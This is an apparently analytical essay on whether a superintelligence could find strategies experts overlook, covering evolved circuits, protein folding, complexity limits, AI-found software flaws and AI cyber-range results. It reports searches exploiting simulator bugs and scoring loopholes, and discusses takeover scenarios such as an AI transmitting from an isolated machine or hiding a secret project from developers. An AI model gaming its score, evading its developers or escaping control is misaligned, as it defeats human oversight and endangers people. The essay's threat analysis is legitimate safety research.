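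Replacing the transistors in the real oscillators with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, because the oscilloscope was part of the circuit.

The radio circuits scored well on Layzell's measure without doing what he wanted. They still count as workable strategies because the search selected circuits only by their score.

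### What a circuit diagram leaves out

Nobody could have predicted either result from a circuit diagram. A diagram shows the parts and their intended connections, but not a disturbance that travels through the power supply or the computer on the next desk. A digital diagram also represents every signal as a 0 or a 1. Real logic gates are groups of transistors that amplify a continuously varying voltage, and they behave like the diagram only if the designer follows certain rules, which Thompson's algorithm didn't have to follow.

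Thompson explains that engineers accept these rules because predicting everything a circuit might do would require solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, at every stage of the design. This is impractical, so they divide the circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and combine them. The limits make a design understandable, but they exclude a large share of the circuits that would work.

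These engineers knew more than the tenth-century reader with a drawing of an air conditioner. They knew about electromagnetic coupling and how a radio works, but they didn't know how strongly these particular cells affected one another and had no reason to measure it. If someone had shown them Thompson's final configuration, they probably wouldn't have recognised it as a tone detector, which comes close to strong cognitive uncontainability. But they could have found out within seconds by loading it onto the chip and playing the two tones.

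Thompson did predict the general kind of result. He removed the usual design rules because he expected the search to use physical behaviour that they ruled out, but he couldn't have said which behaviour.

Players of a board game can overlook the physics or software it runs on. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that won many games by playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited the game. A complete analysis of the rules would not have revealed this strategy, because it depended on how the other students had written their programs.

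### When the search runs in a simulation

A simulation is also a simplified description, and a search inside one may find the simulation's errors instead of a real solution. Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. An evolutionary algorithm scored candidates using a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but they ended the collaboration after the next results broke a different physical law.

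Robert Feldt had a similar experience in 1997 with a simulated system for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The algorithm quickly found nearly perfect solutions that applied an enormous braking force. The number was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and registered no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

But a simulated search can also find something real that experts have ruled out. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. The program randomly combined virtual versions of the equipment in his laboratory and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement gave an interesting result, the program added it to its toolbox as a new component that later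 attempts could use.

Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible matching states, which can be pictured as both red, both green or both blue. He reasoned that two such pairs could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and so at most nine-dimensional entanglement. A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten-dimensional entanglement.

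Krenn had assumed in his calculation that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, all four photons came from the same crystal, but which crystal was undetermined under quantum mechanics. This uncertainty gave the photons an extra possibility to share. Krenn and his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, discussed the result for several days before they understood it. The program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn hadn't known about. He said nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement before.

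This is a more worrying failure than overlooking one design among many. Like the physicists at Los Alamos, Krenn had derived a limit that was supposed to cover every possible arrangement, but one of his assumptions was false. Ord and colleagues' formula allows for this sort of mistake. The simulator already had an accurate rule for what each piece of equipment does, so the program didn't need new experiments or break any physical law. The carbon model was apparently reliable only for the arrangements its makers had expected somebody to try.

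Experts sometimes have a good reason for leaving a strategy out. Dharna and colleagues also describe a neural network that learned to control the superheated plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the reactor's physicists, who hadn't thought it possible. But it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and its score didn't include the risk of damage. The physicists had known about the coils and had known that using them this way was a bad idea. They asked the team not to do it again because they were afraid that the reactor would eventually break.

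### How researchers collected these stories

Stories like these are memorable partly because people selected them for being surprising. For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 as what they called a "greatest hits" collection. For the 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues used social media and their professional networks to ask for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also wrote to researchers who they thought might have a good story, including some who had told them one at a conference. Of the 26 accounts they published, 16 were new and 10 came from public sources.

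Collections like this can show that something happens, but not how often. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and twenty-six surprises would be a lot from 100 experiments but very few from a million. Dharna and colleagues may be right that creativity and even mischief are the rule for AI agents, not the exception, but collecting stories can't show it.

People can also leave out the ordinary results when they retell an anecdote. In the story of the evolved radio, they say that the search produced a receiver instead of an oscillator, but they don't mention that half the runs produced the oscillator Layzell wanted. Bird and Layzell report that figure in their paper, but they don't say how many of the other ten runs produced a radio.

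Lehman and colleagues warn about a bias in the other direction. Readers tend to think they would have predicted a surprising result once somebody has explained it. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers' surprise, but it doesn't tell us how many searches found nothing. A few good examples show that people sometimes miss workable strategies, as the argument's second premise requires. To estimate how likely this is in a new domain, we would also need to know about the failed searches.

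### Whether thought alone could have found them

Thompson's search had unusually favourable conditions. Each trial took five seconds, and no configuration could damage the chip. If a trial had taken a day, the same number of trials would have taken nearly 700 years. The score also had to reward small improvements. His earlier experiments recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and they failed.

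The algorithm was not intelligent and encoded far less knowledge of electronics than any engineer has. Its search advantage came from testing real circuits without following the usual design rules. Every trial on the chip included all the effects that the diagram left out, whether or not anybody knew about them. A much more intelligent agent without access to the chip might not have had this advantage.

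One objection to using these circuits as evidence about a superintelligence is that the results were fragile and an agent that could only think would never have found them. Bird and Layzell provide good support for the second point. They simulated one of their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuit to have, and the simulated version didn't oscillate. They argue that evolving a new kind of sensor in a simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences the circuit can respond to.

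The objection is convincing for the exact circuits, because they depended on small differences between individual parts that no one could work out without measuring the parts. It is less convincing for the general ideas behind the circuits. When Layzell added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked, just as the real one had. A more careful modeller could have included the oscilloscope from the start. A superintelligence that knew ordinary physics could work out that the tracks on a circuit board might serve as an aerial. It would probably still need trials to make a receiver work on a particular board. It might need far fewer than an evolutionary algorithm, but these experiments don't show how many.

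Thompson thought the fragility might be avoidable. His circuit worked at all the temperatures it had been exposed to while evolving, so he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he said success was not certain. Fragility also matters less to a searcher that can keep testing. Adapting the circuit to a new part of the chip took 100 generations, or about 5,000 trials over seven hours. But an agent that had to act once, on a machine it had never measured, could not rely on a design like this.

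Layzell's circuits make Yudkowsky's example of a machine that turns its transistors into a radio more plausible, but those circuits only received signals. A receiver's success appears in its own output, so the search could reward it immediately. An AI trying to transmit from an isolated computer couldn't directly tell whether anyone had picked up the signal. Without a reply or some other sign, it couldn't improve its transmitter by trial and error and would have to rely on what it already understood about its hardware.

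## Protein structure: a problem called intractable

Thompson's algorithm could test 250,000 circuits because each trial took only five seconds. Other problems have so many candidates that no searcher, however fast, could test more than a tiny fraction of them. For decades, predicting the shape of a protein looked like one of these problems. If no reasoner could have solved it, people could have dismissed any plan that depended on it without examining the details.

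A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A gene specifies the chain, using three letters of DNA for each amino acid. Human DNA contains instructions for about 20,000 proteins, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved?* (2020). The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Many enzymes, for example, speed up a chemical reaction by holding the reacting molecules in a pocket on their surface. Many drugs work by blocking such a pocket, so knowing the pocket's shape helps chemists. Fortune (2020) suggested that predicting shapes could cut years and hundreds of millions of dollars from bringing a new medicine to market.

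Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory is slow. *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024) describes how the molecular biologists John Kendrew and Max Perutz set out to model a protein in the early 1950s, starting with a slab of sperm whale meat. Kendrew's team published the first structure, of the muscle protein myoglobin, in 1958. It had none of the symmetry biologists had expected, so there was no obvious rule for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids.

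### Counting the possible shapes

In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal explained why a protein can't find its shape by trying them all. Take a chain of 100 units and suppose that each unit can bend in only three ways. Then

number of combinations = 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

A protein chain that sampled 10¹³ combinations per second would need about 10²⁷ years to go through every combination, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

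Since proteins do fold, Levinthal concluded that something must guide the chain to its shape. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chain consists of ten groups of ten units, and that each group can settle independently. Each group has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so trying every combination in all ten groups takes about 590,000 trials, or about 60 billionths of a second at the same speed.

Many long proteins fold in sections called domains. In an online discussion, one researcher described how his laboratory had altered a gene so that cells built a protein much faster but with the same sequence of amino acids. Each domain no longer had time to finish folding before the next one appeared, so the domains interfered with each other and the protein didn't work.

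Levinthal's number does rule out exhaustive search for everybody. A computer that checked 10¹³ combinations per second could check every combination for a chain of 42 units in a year, and one a million times faster could do so for a chain of only 55 units in the same time. If exhaustive search were the only way to predict a protein's shape, a superintelligence would hardly do better than people.

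### What the hardness proofs prove

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no efficient method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

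In 1998, computer scientists proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard. In this version, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, and the chain lies on the points of a grid without crossing itself. The best fold puts the most pairs of water-repelling amino acids next to each other, not counting pairs that are already neighbours on the chain.

The proof shows that, if P and NP are different, no efficient method finds the best fold for every possible chain. It doesn't show that the best fold is hard to find for most chains or for the chains in living things, or that a nearly perfect fold is hard to find. The proof also concerns chains with no limit on their length, whereas a real protein has a fixed length.

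A real protein also doesn't have to find the best fold. If you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, a film forms that connects the pegs by a short network. Finding the shortest possible network is NP-hard, and the film doesn't always find it. It can settle into a network that no small change would shorten, even though a shorter one exists. Proteins can get stuck in the same way. In prion diseases, some proteins reach a stable shape that they normally can't get to, and then cause others to do the same.

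Some years before AlphaFold, Yudkowsky claimed in an online discussion that "protein folding cannot be NP-hard", because the physical universe is not known to solve NP-hard problems. Others in the discussion pointed out that this was a mistake. NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of problems, some of which can be very easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but anyone can do it for two cities.

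He had a better argument based on evolution. A secure hash function turns a text into a code, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole code unpredictably. If folding worked like this, changing one amino acid would usually give a protein a completely different shape, and evolution couldn't improve proteins by small steps. Because evolution does improve them this way, similar amino acid chains must usually have similar shapes. A predictor can therefore learn about one protein from another.

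Proteins still fold faster in nature than a computer can simulate. A simulation of moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so covering a thousandth of a second takes around 10¹² steps. By the early 2010s, such simulations could fold 12 small proteins fairly well, but larger ones needed much more computing.

### What people predicted

Yudkowsky's early claim was about designing proteins. His 2006 draft of the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) described a possible route to molecular machinery. First, an AI solves protein folding well enough to write DNA for proteins that "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction". It then orders the proteins from laboratories by e-mail. He imagined this might take about a week.

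Designing a protein means finding a chain that will perform a given task, rather than predicting how a given chain will fold. Yudkowsky has since explained that he argued only that a superintelligence could solve folding for specially chosen proteins, because a designer could pick ones that fold predictably. He had thought natural proteins would be harder.

It is harder to establish what the sceptics claimed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve folding without planet-sized supercomputers. This is his paraphrase, and the critics are asking a question, not claiming that the problem is impossible. The technologist Ramez Naam wrote that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult", as quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam was arguing that making an AI more intelligent might be exponentially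 difficult too. Some cases of folding may well be that hard, so AlphaFold doesn't refute his sentence, but it makes folding a poor example of a barrier to AI.

One participant in the NP-hardness discussion came closer to predicting what happened. He expected an AI to make good progress on proteins that already exist, but thought finding a chain that folds into an arbitrary new shape might be much harder. He also thought modifying existing proteins would be enough for almost any purpose, but that claim is still unproven.

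### How AlphaFold 2 avoided the search

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein without retracing how the chain folds. It does this in four steps.

1. It searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If a change at position 10 usually comes with a change at position 80, the two positions may touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one requires a matching change in the other.
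3. A neural network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related and repeatedly corrects it. The entries have to be consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
4. A second part of the network places the amino acids in space, and the system feeds the result back in to refine it.

DeepMind trained the network on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. The network learned which sequence patterns go with which shapes, so it did not have to search through Levinthal's combinations. These learned patterns are the guidance in the probability model. The system also estimates how accurate each part of a prediction is, which helps biologists decide what to check.

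In 2020, AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP14, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design.

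Levinthal's number correctly showed that trying every possible shape of a protein would take too long, but it was a mistake to conclude that prediction was hopeless. People could have recognised the mistake at the time, because cells fold proteins every day and evolution had been altering proteins for billions of years. It was harder to predict that a specialised program far below human intelligence in most respects would solve so much of the problem by 2020.

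AlphaFold's success also depended on decades of experiments. In 1958, with only one known structure to learn from, the same program would have been useless however powerful its computer was. A superintelligence might have learned more from fewer examples, or used physics to make up for some of the missing data, but AlphaFold provides no evidence of how much this would have helped.

### What is still difficult

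AlphaFold 2 works best on a protein that has many known relatives and one stable shape. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA. But *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* reports that these tools can't simulate how proteins change over time or what they do inside a cell.

Movement matters because many proteins work by changing shape. Some proteins, and long sections of many others, have no fixed shape, so a single predicted structure can't describe them. AlphaFold usually gives these sections a low confidence score. A critic discussed in Mind Matters (2025), a site run by an organisation that promotes intelligent design, thought AlphaFold was hardly a revolution because it couldn't predict a protein's movements from one nanosecond to the next. The article's writer agreed about the limitation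 but found that verdict too strong.

Protein design has also advanced. In early 2008, researchers used the program Rosetta to design a protein with a function nobody had observed in nature. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target. These rates are excellent for many purposes, because a laboratory can make a few dozen designs and keep the best.

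The same success rate would be much less useful to an agent that had to build a complicated machine without testing the parts. If a machine needs ten new proteins, and each has an independent 50% chance of working, all ten work only about 0.1% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, all ten work about 90% of the time. Attaching to a target is also much simpler than assembling molecular machinery, which Yudkowsky's scenario requires. He has acknowledged that AlphaFold 2 can't take a desired chemical function and produce a protein that performs it in a living or watery environment.

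*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* gives a reason to doubt that AlphaFold's success will extend to every protein chain. Natural proteins are the ones that evolution could find and that fold reliably. They may be a small set of easy cases among many hard ones, in which case success with them is little evidence of success with the rest. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from AlphaFold that a superintelligence could predict how any chain would behave.

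A designer doesn't have to predict how every chain folds, though, and can avoid those whose folding is hard to predict. In another discussion, someone compared the problem to Lego. Working out what a long, arbitrary set of building instructions will produce can be very laborious, but writing instructions for a wall with a cross-shaped hole is easy, partly because many different sets would work. However, each extra requirement reduces the choice of designs. A protein that must fold predictably, carry out a reaction and work alongside nine others may have few suitable designs, or none that anybody can identify without experiments.

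### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

Gwern wants to refute the general argument that most important tasks belong to classes such as NP-hard, so agents can solve only small instances of them. According to this argument, a better agent can solve only slightly larger instances than a worse one, so it gets slightly greater rewards, which have only small consequences in the long run.

The second step is correct for some methods. If each extra unit triples the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about six more units. If the work instead grows with the square of the problem's size, the same computer can handle a problem about 32 times as large. An agent can look for a method that scales better.

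Gwern's main reply is that proofs of hardness are usually about finding exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. His best example is planning the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found the shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would gain little from closing that gap.

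People can also change a hard problem into an easier one. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way by sight, its owner can put barcodes on the floor. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape instead of the whole folding process, and a protein designer can choose a different amino acid chain.

He also disputes the claim that small advantages have small consequences. Going by its 2016 rating, the chess engine Komodo should have scored about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would have won a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Naam had calculated that if designing intelligence is an *N*² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could only design one 70% as intelligent as itself, but Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself instead.

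These replies refute the claim that complexity theory limits AI to near the human level, but they don't show that any particular problem has a good approximation. Showing that requires studying the problem itself, including how accurate the answer needs to be.

### When the approximation isn't good enough

titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds, makes this point from his own field, computational physics. One of the standard problems there is to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, among other things. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but can't solve it exactly. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons and ten grid points in each dimension, merely describing the state of the electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

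Physicists therefore use approximations. The table gives titotal's estimates of how long two common methods would take on a 128-core supercomputer, assuming the faster one needs a minute for 100 electrons.

| Electrons | Cheaper method (LDA) | More accurate method (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods count as efficient in computer science because their running time grows as a fixed power of the number of electrons, but the better one is still impractical for large systems. The faster method often gives half the true band gap or less, while the full version of the better one is off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No known method can guarantee an error below 1% for every material.

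A superintelligence might find a better approximation. titotal accepts that machine learning or quantum computers may help, but he objects to assuming that a better approximation must exist. An AI would also have limited computing power, and if it used half of that on a secret protein project, its developers might replace it with a faster model or investigate why it was so slow.

He applies this to Yudkowsky's plan for building molecular machinery from proteins ordered by e-mail. He guesses, with a probability above 99%, that at least one step is impossible to compute in practice, meaning that an AI couldn't get it right within a few tries with little or no experimentation. He says that these are impressions and that some steps are outside his expertise. An AI that needs experiments will need more time and make more mistakes, and people will have more chances to notice, but he doesn't conclude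 that it could never take over the world.

Yudkowsky has replied to arguments of this kind that the same style of thinking would have ruled out AlphaFold in 2008. His reply is a good reason not to treat a messy physical problem as unsolvable just because it can't be calculated exactly. But AlphaFold could learn from an archive of measured examples, and everyone knew that proteins fold. Nobody has an archive of working molecular factories of the kind he describes, so an AI might have to create the data first. titotal's conclusion about experiments seems better supported than his figure of 99%.

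### What a real limit would forbid

Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, correctly argues that if P and NP are different, they are different for every possible reasoner, however intelligent. Even a superintelligence would then have no efficient method for solving every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. But as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in a passage that Gwern quotes, robots wouldn't need such a method to defeat humanity, only imperfect methods that were better than ours.

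Complexity gives more protection when somebody has chosen hard instances, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers. Proving that P and NP are different wouldn't by itself make a cipher safe, because the instances it used could still be easy. Cryptographers therefore look for problems in which nearly every instance seems hard. Protein folding is different because evolution kept the chains that fold reliably.

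Physics also imposes limits. Raye mentions Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A cipher with 256-bit keys has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If a conventional computer at room temperature erased just one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would use more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. To break the cipher, a superintelligence would need a flaw in it or a different kind of computer.

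It could also read protected messages without breaking the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency has intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware in them, stolen keys, and exploited mistakes in the software that surrounds a cipher. A proof that the cipher is hard to break doesn't rule out any of these methods.

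## Software flaws that years of expert review had missed

A mistake that lets an attacker get around a good cipher may be only a few lines long, in a program that experts have read and tested for years. Those experts usually had all the facts they needed. Thompson's circuits used physical effects that no diagram showed, but the source code of an open-source program is public and contains every instruction its developers wrote. Experts still miss mistakes because nobody has the time or attention to work out everything those instructions could do.

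### Why nobody can examine every state

A program's state is everything it holds in memory at one moment. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so one kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The number of ways to run a program grows similarly with each option it offers. curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has 278 command-line options, according to its lead developer in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). If each could only be on or off, there would be about 5 × 10⁸³ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

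Developers therefore use methods that each cover part of this space. In code review, a person reads the program and reasons about it. A reviewer who correctly concludes, for example, that a certain number can never be negative can account for an enormous number of states at once, but a wrong conclusion can lead them to overlook just as many. Reviewers can also easily miss a problem that depends on two distant parts of the program.

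Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It tests the program's actual behavior, including behavior its developers thought impossible, but only on the inputs it generates. Suppose a crash occurs only when one 32-bit number in the input has a particular value. A fuzzer trying 1,000 random inputs a second would take about 50 days on average to hit it. If two such numbers both had to be right, it would take nearly 600 million years.

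Many fuzzers shorten the search by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the program and trying variations of it, much as Thompson's algorithm kept its better circuits. If getting one number right leads to new code, the fuzzer can keep that number while it looks for the other, and the search takes about 100 days. This method doesn't help when getting one number right changes nothing that the fuzzer can detect.

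In formal verification, developers write an exact specification of what a program must or must not do, then prove that the code obeys it in every possible state. If a program has room for 100 values, for example, they might prove that it never tries to store a 101st. Like Shannon's proof about chess with passing, such a proof covers inputs that nobody has imagined. But it takes a lot of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. curl has about 185,000 lines, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

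### Old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for flaws. The model ranked a program's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting at the top of the ranking. Each copy read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check whether they were real. In the probability model's terms, reading the code provided guidance for the search, and running the program provided verification.

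The oldest flaw reported had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network by combining two mistakes. The first left a number unchecked, which did no harm by itself. The second caused a crash only if that number was both below one limit and above another, higher limit, which seems impossible. But OpenBSD compared these numbers by a method that fails when they are extremely far apart, and without the check, they could be. A reviewer who noticed only one of the mistakes could reasonably have dismissed it.

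Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding such a flaw, a thousand runs will miss it 37% of the time, so even a search on this scale can't rule out another comparable flaw.

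FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, had a 16-year-old flaw. FFmpeg numbers the pieces, or slices, of each video frame, counting from zero, and uses 65,535 to mean that a position belongs to no slice. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame. If a frame has 65,536, the last slice gets the reserved number, and the program writes outside the memory it should be using. The original mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

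Neither fuzzers nor human reviewers found it after that, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. One likely reason is that every extra slice runs through the same code as the one before, so a fuzzer that searches for new code is unlikely to keep adding slices. Someone reading the code needs only to ask what happens at the limit. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. They found it and several more important ones in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total.

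Mozilla's engineers used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix 22 flaws in version 148 of the Firefox browser, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. SC Media reports that the model found the first of these within 20 minutes. With a later model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed another 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

Few of the 271 flaws had their own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, so SecurityWeek inferred that many were probably minor. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later listed 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the flaws Mozilla chose to describe was 20 years old. Another was 15 years old and depended on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, appeared only in a table with more than 65,535 rows. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared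 with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A high rating doesn't mean Mozilla has shown that an attack is possible, and an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take control of the browser.

### How many of the reports were right

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found thousands of additional serious flaws in other software. Developers had completely fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when Anthropic published this claim, so outsiders couldn't check most of them. Hired experts had examined 198 reports and given 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. But Anthropic sent them the reports that seemed most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published digital fingerprints of reports it was still keeping secret so that people could check some of its claims later.

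The results for curl are more mixed. In May 2026, curl's maintainers confirmed only one of five vulnerabilities that a scan with Mythos Preview had reported. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 more reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the remaining four were not bugs, and the fourth recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

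Yet the same service had found a serious flaw in curl, which Anthropic reported in September. It was only the third since 2021 that curl's maintainers had rated high in severity. An attacker could in principle have used it to run code on someone else's machine, though Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely have just crashed curl. Aisle, a security company, has used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other person or group ever has. Outside experts had audited curl several times before.

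Verification probably explains part of the difference between curl's record and Firefox's. An automatic tool can detect when a program misuses memory, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 flaws that Anthropic sent it after a search with Opus 4.6. But no tool can decide whether anyone would ever use curl in the way a report describes. Stenberg complains that models combine options in crazy ways that hardly anyone would try, then report the result as a vulnerability. Mozilla's early experiments with models that only read the code produced too many false positives to be practical, but this changed when the models could write and run their own tests.

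### From single flaws to long plans

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to exploit it. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Taking over a whole network requires many such steps, and each depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

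The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The AI agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later did better than any model before it.

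A little arithmetic shows why completion rates can rise so quickly. If each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

chance of completing all 32 steps = *s*³²

An agent that finishes 30% of the time needs a success rate at each step, *s*, of about 96.3%, and one that finishes 60% of the time needs about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the chance of finishing. Real steps aren't equally hard, agents can retry some of them, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate. But an improvement too small to show clearly in short tests can make a long plan practical.

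METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the same kind of growth on software tasks. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. This length, called the system's time horizon, was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI calculated from METR's results that time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about a sevenfold increase each year.

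A system with a long time horizon can still fail often. If the risk of failing were the same in every hour of work, a system that completed 16-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. An agent that gets only one try at a plan needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

AISI has underestimated how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend, completing nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited set. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

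### A network with no planned way in

AISI had deliberately built the route through The Last Ones. It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

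AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* in December 2026. Mathur reports the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The table shows these results beside AISI's earlier ones.

| Network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
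| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial system | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

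A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says both successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

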